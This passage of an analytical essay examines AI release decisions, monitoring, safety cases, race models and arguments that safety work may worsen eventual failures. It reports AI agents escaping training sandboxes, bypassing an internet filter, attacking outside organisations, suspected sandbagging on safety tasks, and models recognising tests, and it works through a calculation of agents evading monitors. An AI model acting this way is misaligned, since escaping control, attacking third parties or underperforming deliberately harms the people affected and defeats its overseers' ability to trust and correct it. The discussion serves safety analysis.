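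Several people objected when Astra came out. Transformer called the launch irresponsible and quoted Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt took the drop in particular misbehaviours from a high rate to almost zero as a sign of "papering over specific problems" while the motives behind them remained. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak said he was "deeply worried" by the decline in monitoring, and his colleague Marcus Williams suspected that Astra was deliberately doing poor work on safety tasks it disliked.

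OpenAI revised the system card on 9 September to stress that an absence of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in every setting. That warning would have been more useful before the launch. In the company's defence, as well as using the alignment results, it extended its internal monitoring to every outside use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes a significant amount of computing power.

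The weak step in OpenAI's argument that Astra was safe was the inference from behaviour in tests to behaviour everywhere else. OpenAI never argued that Astra was safe because it was good at mathematics or because customers liked it, so the critique in its simplest form doesn't describe this decision. But a performance gain may have made the weak inference more tempting. Customers want a model that stays within its instructions, so OpenAI could use one test result both as a safety finding and as an advertisement. A company has little commercial reason to look for flaws in such a result.

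OpenAI did act on a bad result soon afterwards. It shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Alignment tests can evidently stop a release, which is evidence against the view that companies run them only for show. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny at the time, and the critique is mostly about failures that tests miss, whereas the tests caught this one.

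### Use inside the companies

A decision about public release cannot prevent harm that a model has already done. The attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Claude models both happened during testing. Carlsmith used the term "unintentional deployment" for the possibility that a system gains influence over the outside world by getting out of its training environment.

Models used inside the companies may have fewer safeguards than the public versions. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, published in *Fortune*, Gioino (2026) reports a briefing by Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI. Chan said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He thought that running them with their hacking safeguards off was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents, though he didn't point to a specific one. OpenAI had switched its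 safeguards off before the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic says its models were running without the public versions' monitoring and classifiers when they broke into three companies. Chan also doubted that the tests companies publish before a release represent the settings in which the models have been used.

OpenAI now treats internal use more like a release. Astra-based models must pass alignment tests before staff can use them, then go through a period of restricted use before they become widely available inside the company as coding agents. OpenAI monitors all their tool use. These rules close a gap, but they also mean that another decision depends partly on alignment results. If Astra can tell when OpenAI is testing it, those results may mislead the company as badly when it decides on internal use as when it decides on public release.

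### Two pauses in training

OpenAI also stopped some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer while it trained on a smaller scale and gathered more evidence of alignment. That run restarted on 28 August, but some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

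Under its new monitoring rules, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In June, by contrast, on-call staff let the hacking test continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

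The improvements didn't prevent another escape. Gioino reports that OpenAI disclosed it in late September and paused training for the second time in three months. The Press Trust of India article *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

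OpenAI halted its work on 20 September even though Astra's excellent alignment results were less than three weeks old. That counts against the idea that good results had made the company complacent. But both pauses followed obvious failures, so they don't show what OpenAI would do about a danger that hadn't yet caused an incident, which is when false confidence would matter most.

### Safety cases

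On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before training continues. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific setting. The idea is much older than AI, and operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write safety cases for their regulators. A developer can list results in a system card and leave readers to draw their own conclusions, but in a safety case it has to state its claims and explain how each piece of evidence supports them.

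For a training run, the main claim might be that no agent will attack anyone outside the company. A developer could support it by arguing that the model is unlikely to try, that the sandbox would probably hold if it did, and that monitors would probably catch an agent that got out. Suppose the model tries in 1% of runs, the sandbox fails against 5% of attempts, and the monitors miss 20% of escapes. If these failures are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is 1 in 10,000 per run.

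A reviewer can dispute each number and the assumption of independence. A model that is good at hiding its intentions may be more likely both to pass an alignment test and to get past a monitor. If the monitors would miss 80% of escapes by such a model, the chance of an undetected escape rises to 4 in 10,000. If the alignment test was also wrong, and the model tries to escape in 10% of runs, the chance is 40 in 10,000. OpenAI's decision on Astra depended on this kind of relationship between tests and monitoring, and a safety case would have had to address it openly.

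Requiring a safety case would probably have helped with the GPT-4o update. Someone would have had to argue in writing that the model wasn't harmfully sycophantic, on the grounds that trial users liked it, and a competent reviewer would have rejected that argument. The safety case could also have omitted sycophancy, since it would cover only the dangers its writers thought of. But OpenAI's staff had already been discussing sycophancy, and the testers who felt uneasy would have had a specific claim to dispute.

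A safety case would have made less difference to Astra. OpenAI had real alignment tests and wasn't using a performance gain as evidence of safety, at least not openly. A safety case built on those tests would have been only as good as the tests. It could have forced the company to explain why a perfect score on one simulated hacking exercise should carry over to other situations, but a reviewer who wanted to approve the release could have accepted a weak explanation.

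Better performance could also affect a release decision by increasing the model's benefits. "Safe enough" usually means safe enough given the benefits, and larger benefits can be a legitimate reason to accept some risk. To keep the benefits separate from the evidence about the size of the risk, a developer would have to estimate the risk before weighing the benefits.

The developer could also set its limits in advance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at Astra's launch that the company would hold back further scaling if its ability to monitor alignment fell below a certain level. Transformer complained that nobody outside the company knew what that level was, or whether Astra had already reached it. If OpenAI wrote a number into the safety case before training began, it would be harder for the company to move the limit to suit a model it was eager to sell.

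A safety case therefore protects well against a developer who simply assumes that a better product is safer. But it offers little protection when a developer has good test results and wants to believe them, unless someone outside the company can read the whole argument, run further tests and refuse permission for the release. OpenAI released Astra even though Korbak and Williams, who had inside knowledge, had serious doubts about it.

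## What the alignment bonus does to competition between developers

When a company uses a safety method to improve its product, its rivals have to respond, and their response might be good for safety. AE Studio takes this view in its argument for a negative alignment tax. It thinks so much money is behind AI that companies will build stronger systems whether or not anyone knows how to make them safe. It therefore expects companies to reject safety methods that hold them back and adopt ones that improve performance, because a company that doesn't will fall behind. The best case it can imagine is a method that removes the risk of human extinction and is so useful that nobody can compete without it.

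AE Studio's main example is RLHF, which it thinks the leading companies adopted because they had to, and probably not out of concern about catastrophe. AE Studio concedes that RLHF is far from perfect and probably won't work on much stronger systems.

Critics can accept all of this and still expect a worse outcome because, as Guest and colleagues warned, a more useful model brings in money and speeds up work on the next one. The two predictions are compatible, since every company could adopt the safer method and then sooner reach the point where that method stops working. The two sides disagree about whether the added safety is worth the lost time.

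### What rivals would copy

AE Studio's prediction is most likely to hold if rivals can't get the performance without the safety, but with RLHF they can to some extent. A company can train for helpfulness alone, as Anthropic did with some of its models in 2022, and still get a very helpful assistant. A careless company would probably still train its model not to give embarrassing answers, but competition wouldn't force it to do more.

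AE Studio is more excited about "prosocial" methods, which would make an AI consider other people's interests when making decisions. It hopes that an AI needs this to work well with people, so a company couldn't remove it without making the AI worse at that work. It calls the general idea of a negative alignment tax fairly speculative.

A bonus can also improve today's products without changing the most important comparison, which is whether safe or dangerous transformative AI can be built sooner. Suppose alignment work makes today's products 10% better, but a safe AI that could transform the economy would take twelve years to build and a dangerous one only eight. Despite the bonus, the first company to build a transformative AI would probably build a dangerous one. AE Studio accepts that improving today's products is different from making safe transformative AI faster to build, and hopes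 for methods powerful enough to make the safe AI arrive first.

The case for an alignment bonus looks stronger when compared with the effects of an alignment tax. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that without regulation, cautious developers will adopt safety methods that slow them down, while reckless ones will skip those methods and pull ahead. Safety research could then leave a more reckless company in the lead. This argument depends on the alignment tax being positive. If a safety method made cautious developers faster, either they would pull ahead or reckless developers would have to adopt it too.

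The effect of a safety method also depends on who uses it. An obedient model will help a careless company build a dangerous successor, and tools for understanding a neural network can help engineers build the next one faster. Safety work can still do more good than harm. If AI that nobody can control is a much bigger danger than AI that obeys the wrong people, obedience is worth having even if it brings powerful AI sooner. Delay also carries a risk, because computing power keeps accumulating and a later breakthrough could put all of it to use at once.

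### Christiano's defence of RLHF research

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) answered the charge that his own work had sped up the race. Writing in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, he thought RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other companies would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

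He also doubted that holding RLHF back would have gained much useful time, because people would have underestimated what models could do and then invested more suddenly when they found out. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, so a slower start followed by a faster finish could be a bad trade.

A commenter objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI development as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano credited other causes: ChatGPT was easy for anyone to try, OpenAI had designed it for conversation, and the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He thought people would have noticed the improvement by the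 release of GPT-4 at the latest.

Christiano and the commenter disagreed less than it first seemed. The commenter put total investment in AI for 2023 at $200 to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano readily accepted an increase of that size, and thought it might bring powerful AI forward by a week or two. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because this money would go more directly towards general AI. Both were guessing, and neither could observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released ChatGPT without RLHF.

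When Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved in public, one commenter took this as a sign that a chatbot trained without RLHF couldn't succeed commercially. Others replied that Microsoft might have trained it badly. Nobody in the exchange knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it.

Christiano also responded to the objection that RLHF creates a false sense of security. He argued that people who run into a problem RLHF can fix will use RLHF at that point, so withholding it wouldn't make them look for a deeper solution. He thought critics were too optimistic about how often superficial problems lead to deep fixes. This is a good reply to anyone who wants researchers to avoid RLHF, but it doesn't show that people who use RLHF judge the remaining risk correctly. Christiano also warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment.

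### A race between teams

Economists and political scientists have built formal models of AI races that make each side's assumptions easier to see. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

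A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now faces an extra risk ε of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

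se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, all the teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1, two completely hostile teams choose s = 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five such teams choose s = 0.2, which gives an 80% chance.

In this race, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each of the two hostile teams knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows its rival's. A team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

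In this model, each unit of safety takes away one unit of capability, which is an alignment tax. Suppose a new method halves the tax, so that the team with the highest c − s/2 wins. This ranks the teams in the same order as 2c − s, so halving the tax has the same effect as doubling μ. The two hostile teams now choose complete safety, and the chance of disaster falls to zero. If safety added to a team's score, as it would with an alignment bonus, every team would choose complete safety however many rivals it had, which is the strongest form of AE Studio's prediction.

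The critics' prediction also fits the model as long as some tax remains. If the better product attracts two more teams, all four choose s = 2/4 = 0.5, and the chance of disaster returns to 50%.

With a true bonus, extra teams would do no harm, so the critics' case has to rest on something the model leaves out. Their best option is probably to challenge its assumption that teams know how safe their AI is. If raters and tests miss some faults, a team might seem to reach complete safety while the real value of s is much lower, and nothing in the race would correct the mistake.

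### When performance makes safety harder or easier

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, allow performance to make safety either harder or easier. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between the two:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

p is performance and s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power used for performance and safety. A and B measure how productive that computing power is, while α and β measure how quickly p and s grow as X_p and X_s increase.

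The parameter θ sets how performance affects safety. A positive θ means that more powerful systems are harder to make safe, and a negative θ means that better performance makes safety easier. Jensen and colleagues think the negative case could happen where only safe products do well in the market. They give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were capable but unsafe.

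If safety spending stays fixed and performance doubles, the odds change by a factor of 2^(−θ). The table starts from a 10% chance of disaster. Its last column shows the result if the developer instead doubles both kinds of spending, with α = β = 0.5. The values of θ are illustrative.

| θ | Odds of safety if performance doubles | Chance of disaster if performance doubles | Odds of safety if all spending doubles |
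|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −65% | 23.9% | −16% |
| 0.5 | −29% | 13.6% | +19% |
| −0.2 | +15% | 8.8% | +52% |

The last column is relevant to the worry that a bonus draws in money. Extra money can make AI safer even when θ is 0.5, provided developers spend enough of it on safety. Jensen and colleagues found the same pattern when two identical developers compete and choose their own spending. Cheaper computing power made the outcome safer when θ was below α/β and more dangerous when θ was above it. They observed this in numerical solutions for many sets of values but did not prove it.

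Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. A negative θ means that performance helps safety, which isn't quite the same as an alignment bonus, where safety training helps performance. In these equations, money spent on safety never improves the product.

The model does allow for complacency, because developers can overestimate A. Suppose a developer thinks safety spending is twice as productive as it really is, and spends just enough to reach what it believes are 9 to 1 odds against disaster. The real odds are 4.5 to 1, so the chance of disaster is 18% instead of 10%. With α at 0.5, the developer has spent only a quarter of what real odds of 9 to 1 would require.

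Jensen and colleagues asked which of two developers an outsider should subsidise if they disagree about A. When only the winner can cause a disaster and the disagreement is large enough, subsidising the developer who thinks safety is hard does more good. When they disagree only a little, it can be safer to subsidise the more optimistic one. The harm done by investors attracted by an alignment bonus may therefore depend on which developer they fund.

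### Spending a safety gain on more risk

A developer can also judge the risk correctly and still use up a safety gain. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which a breakthrough in AI safety makes a system of any given performance safer. Developers can then build a more powerful and riskier system than they would have dared before, and competition pushes them to do it. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, says this can cancel the benefit completely.

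A safety improvement still reduces risk if developers are already building the most powerful systems they can, because they can't turn the extra safety into performance. Oddly, this implies that a small safety improvement may help most when companies don't care about safety, since careful companies are the ones that still have room to increase performance. But an alignment bonus would raise the limit on performance, which the model doesn't account for. Modeling Cooperation expects that developers would then give up some of the safety gain, though probably less than if they had started far below the limit.

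The breakthrough could in principle leave everyone worse off. In Trager's model, this happens only under restrictive assumptions, including a particular rule for who wins the race, and Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice.

A different model produces the same result without competition. Suppose a single developer chooses how much capability C to build, and avoids catastrophe with probability exp(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work available to it. Avoiding catastrophe is worth C + k to the developer, where k is how much it prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S − k if S > k.

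With k = 1 and S = 2, the developer builds one unit of capability and has a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If S doubled and the developer still built one unit, the chance would rise to 78%. Instead it builds three units, and the chance falls to 47%. The developer is better off by its own standards, because it values the extra capability more than the lost safety. This result depends heavily on assuming that capability costs nothing to build and that each unit is worth as much as the last.

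Countries may behave similarly. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled states deciding whether to use a technology before they know how to control its risks. When rivals are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer gives them less reason to do so. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that greater risk-taking will then reduce or reverse the benefit.

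*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic if it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

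In most of these models, developers judge the risk correctly and still take too much of it. That is a problem for the critique, because an alignment bonus could make a race more dangerous even if nobody became complacent.

### An experiment with a simulated race

Evidence about how people behave in such a race is scarce. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports on an experiment with 338 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each taking the role of a company developing a technology. In every round they chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

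The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units of experimental money. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds would face a 30% risk.

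Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

The findings in the title come from later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. When the players were level and the participant had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that raises the rate to about 65%.

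The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). The same estimates imply that a lead slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent.

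Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations don't show that one player's move caused the other's. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people take more risks in a race than they would alone. The players weren't AI developers, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

The experiment tested behaviour in a race where safe development was always slower, so players faced a safety tax rather than an alignment bonus. Testing the bonus would require a version in which a safety measure also speeds players up and players have to estimate the remaining risk themselves. The results give some support to the critique's last step, since players whose rivals took risks tended to take risks too.

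### Pledges to pause and calls to slow down

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. It weakened this promise in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

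This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts when teams know each other's capabilities. In that case, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a team with a rival close behind takes few precautions. The change is weaker evidence of complacency. If Anthropic had been sure its safeguards would always be adequate, it would have lost little by keeping the promise. Weakening it suggests that the company could imagine needing to pause and didn't want to do so while a competitor caught up.

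By September, the heads of several companies were talking about slowing down. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

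According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models.

These calls are hard to reconcile with the idea that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI think safety is nearly solved. But they came after a summer of break-ins by both companies' models, so they don't show what the same people believed in the spring. They are also weak evidence because a company that says it would slow down if everyone else did gives up nothing until everyone else agrees, and it can keep racing in the meantime.

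Developers have more to lose from letting in evaluators, who may find something embarrassing. Letting them in might also have a side effect like the one in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). The paper models a company that makes a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. If a regulator sets a weak safety standard for only the second company, the first can spend less on safety and leave the second to make up the difference. The finished product may then be less safe than it would have been with no rule. Suitable standards for both companies avoid this and can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

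Developers could come to rely on embedded evaluators in the same way and do less checking themselves. The evaluators would be well placed to notice this, since they could compare how many hours a company's own staff spend testing each new model and ask the people who approve its release how likely they think a serious failure is.

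## The argument that safety measures make the eventual failure worse

Outside evaluators could correct a company that overestimates how safe its models are. But the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety work might be dangerous even if every company judged its risks perfectly. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), they argue that safety measures can let AI become more powerful before it fails, and so make the failure worse. They present this as a puzzle, in which reasoning that seems sound leads to a conclusion hardly anyone wants to accept. The paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025.

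### The doomed rock climber

A climber four feet off the ground asks an onlooker for chalk. The onlooker is certain that she will fall before she finishes the climb. Chalk would help her climb higher, but it wouldn't prevent the fall. If she falls early she may break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her, so the onlooker should refuse.

Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

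1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful AI can be expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. The second and third premises are about averages, so an occasional harmless failure by a powerful system would not refute them.

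The argument doesn't apply to most ordinary precautions. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't make scalpels more dangerous over time, and locking a door doesn't make burglars more powerful. Aircraft maintenance checklists are a closer case, since they may have encouraged larger aircraft and therefore deadlier crashes, but Cappelen and colleagues think the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh that harm.

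This argument doesn't depend on developers being complacent. It would apply even to a developer who tested every model thoroughly and published every fault, so better audits wouldn't answer it. In that respect it is stronger than the alignment bonus critique, which fails if developers judge the remaining risk correctly. But the critique requires only that some risk remains, while this argument requires that failure is certain. In Anthropic's analogy, by contrast, the mountain guide might never have an accident.

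Training with an alignment bonus is especially like the chalk, because it raises the expected power of AI at its first failure both by preventing earlier failures and by making the AI more capable. A method with an alignment tax would raise that power less, and a pause in development could stop it from rising at all. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper objected that it overlooks pausing, which the commenter considered the main safety measure people propose. This objection limits the argument's scope but doesn't refute it. Cappelen and colleagues do mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their view.

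### Five generations of AI

A simple example shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose developers build up to five generations of AI, and the harm from a first failure doubles each time, from 2 to 4, 8, 16 and 32. If each unit is 10,000 deaths, even the smallest of these counts as a failure by the paper's definition. If each generation fails with probability p, and development stops at the first failure, the expected harm is

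2p + 4p(1 − p) + 8p(1 − p)² + 16p(1 − p)³ + 32p(1 − p)⁴.

| Chance of failure per generation | Chance of any failure | Average harm if a failure happens | Expected harm | Expected harm if the fifth generation always fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5.2 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 25% | 76% | 8.6 | 6.6 | 14.2 |
| 5% | 23% | 11.7 | 2.6 | 27.4 |

Halving the failure rate from 50% to 25% makes things worse, because more of the failures occur in powerful systems. Cutting it to 5% helps because, although failures are then more than twice as harmful on average as at 50%, there is a 77% chance that none of the five generations fails. The break-even failure rate is about 12%, so safety work that starts from 50% must prevent more than three-quarters of failures in each generation to do any good.

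In the last column, failure is certain for any system that reaches the fifth generation. Expected harm now rises with every improvement in safety, and the 5% case becomes the worst of the three. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on the premise of certain failure. Without that premise, the example is an argument against modest safety gains and in favour of large ones.

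The argument also holds only if harm keeps growing as AI becomes more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a climber who is already high enough to die from a fall loses nothing by climbing higher. If human extinction is the worst possible outcome, then once AI is powerful enough to cause it, safety measures that delay failure don't make the failure any worse. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that there may be no such limit, since an AI could also enslave and torture people.

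### Whether safety can improve faster than danger

Optimists reject the premise of certain failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that making disasters rarer isn't enough, because it gives AI more time to grow before the next one. The example supports them if development continues long enough. Over seven generations instead of five, a constant 5% failure rate gives an expected harm of 9.8, compared with 7 at a 50% rate.

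But the failure rate may also fall from one generation to the next. Suppose it starts at 25% and drops by two-thirds each time, while the harm from a failure still doubles. Then there is a 66% chance that no generation ever fails, even if development never ends, and the total expected harm stays below 1.5. This kind of optimism is coherent, and the disagreement is about whether safety can improve that fast.

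Cappelen and colleagues offer three reasons to doubt it, one of which is **bottlenecking**. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, such as the programmer who writes the monitoring code or the switch that cuts the power, and there is a realistic limit to how reliable any of these can be. However, several safeguards together can be more reliable than any one of them, unless they share the kind of weaknesses that *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* describes.

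They also describe a **perfection barrier**. Safety work has to keep hitting smaller and smaller targets, and the difficulty can grow faster than the targets shrink. For example, hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board. Causing damage doesn't require that precision. This is plausible for accidents, in which a powerful system breaks things without trying to. It is less convincing for an AI that wants to take control, because people would resist, and defeating them might also take a lot of precision.

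The third reason, **equilibrium fluctuation**, is that if the power to protect and the power to harm grow together, the power to harm will sometimes be temporarily ahead, and the later this happens, the more damage it does. This is a reply to optimists who may hope that stronger AI will help with safety work. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne develop the point in a later paper, *AI Survival Stories*. They expect occasional periods when existing safety methods don't cover new abilities, and they expect the risk from these periods to accumulate over thousands of years.

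Small risks accumulate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the danger as a hazard rate, the chance each month that a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already. A constant rate of 0.01 a month gives an 11% chance of catastrophe within a year and about 70% within ten years, and over a long enough period catastrophe is nearly certain. But if the rate falls fast enough, the risk never adds up to certainty, and the paper's model includes a reason why the rate might fall. Safety research, unlike the climber's chalk, produces knowledge that can protect later models as well as current ones.

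The paper also notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes, so we can't yet tell whether the optimists are right. *AI Survival Stories* itself doesn't claim anything close to certainty. It considers four ways humanity might survive: science fails to produce extremely powerful AI, governments ban it, its goals don't lead it to destroy us, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%.

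These estimates don't contradict the earlier paper, because an event that kills 10,000 people is far more likely than the destruction of humanity. The low threshold makes it easier to believe that failure is certain. But it also means that most people would survive the first failure, so what they do afterwards matters a lot.

Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, disputes the claim in *AI Survival Stories* that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. According to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's reply to critics, he points out that countries have conflicting goals without inevitably destroying each other. The three are sympathetic, but answer that peace between countries depends partly on deterrence, which may not work against an AI vastly more powerful than people. They add that they never claimed to have proved that alignment will fail. Without such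 proof, this route to disaster is uncertain, though misuse and accidents could still cause a failure.

### Softening the fall

Another response is to accept that AI will fail and limit the damage, as a safety net could save a climber's life without preventing her fall. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing an antiviral for a virus that an AI is about to spread. But they doubt that such measures would do much against a final catastrophe, because reversing damage takes much finer control than causing it, and death can't be reversed.

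This is a good argument against relying on repairs, but many ways of limiting damage work in advance. For example, a company can restrict what an agent has access to, so that the agent can do less damage when it goes wrong.

Cappelen and colleagues also warn that mitigation could change when failures happen. Spreading failures out over time can increase the average harm even if the average timing stays the same. In the five-generation example, a system certain to fail in the third generation does 8 units of harm, while one equally likely to fail in the first or the fifth does 17 on average. Cappelen and colleagues give no evidence that real measures spread failures out like this.

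They accept one exception. Handles fixed to the rock would make a fall less likely, and the climber could also grab them to slow herself if she fell. She might then be expected to fall from higher up but be hurt less. Suppose the fifth generation always fails, so that halving the failure rate from 50% to 25% raises expected harm from 6 to 14.2. If the same measure also cuts the harm of any failure by 60%, expected harm falls to 5.7, slightly below the original 6. Safety measures that both prevent failures and limit their damage can therefore be exceptions to the argument, and developers could favour these without giving up on prevention.

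### What happens after the first failure

The calculations so far stop at the first failure, and much of the argument's strength depends on that. If developers carry on after every failure, the expected total harm over five generations is 31 at a failure rate of 50%, 15.5 at 25% and 3.1 at 5%, so every improvement in safety lowers the expected harm. An early failure is useful only if it stops people from building the more dangerous systems or makes those systems safer.

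If each failure has a 50% chance of ending development for good, expected total harm is 13.2 at a failure rate of 50% and 10.3 at 25%, so halving the failure rate still reduces harm. It backfires only if each failure has at least a roughly 75% chance of ending development. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion, who accepted that the argument applied to their own alignment methods, noted that people seem to be rushing ahead even without promising methods. If so, developers denied safety measures may simply continue after a failure.

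Cappelen and colleagues discuss this kind of objection as **holism**, which means judging the whole course of events, not just the first failure. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack much larger, but is obviously the right thing to do.

They answer that AI is different because nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen anyway. A superintelligent AI might ignore people, as people mostly ignore ants. The village's destruction might also lead the town to protect itself. They concede that the overall effect of safety measures is complicated. If early failures may or may not prevent later ones, we can't judge from the first failure alone whether safety measures do harm.

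A holist might instead argue that the benefits of AI justify the risk. Cappelen and colleagues call this calculation highly speculative, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. But they accept the same kind of calculation for aircraft, so they must be objecting to the size of the possible disaster and the uncertainty about the benefits.

"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" also considers that people may learn from failure. A climber who breaks her ankle may take more care afterwards than one who is only bruised, so a larger first failure might teach more. The paper replies that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. This assumes that every climb presents the same problem, but a climber who has learned from a fall faces a different problem next time. The paper's better reply is that organisations may learn too slowly to keep up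 with AI. For instance, OpenAI's new precautions after the attack on Hugging Face didn't stop another of its agents from escaping about ten weeks later.

### Whether small failures work as warnings

*AI Survival Stories* extends the argument that early failures are valuable with its "Crucial Scenario", in which a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to halt AI development, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Preventing accidents may therefore make a ban less likely.

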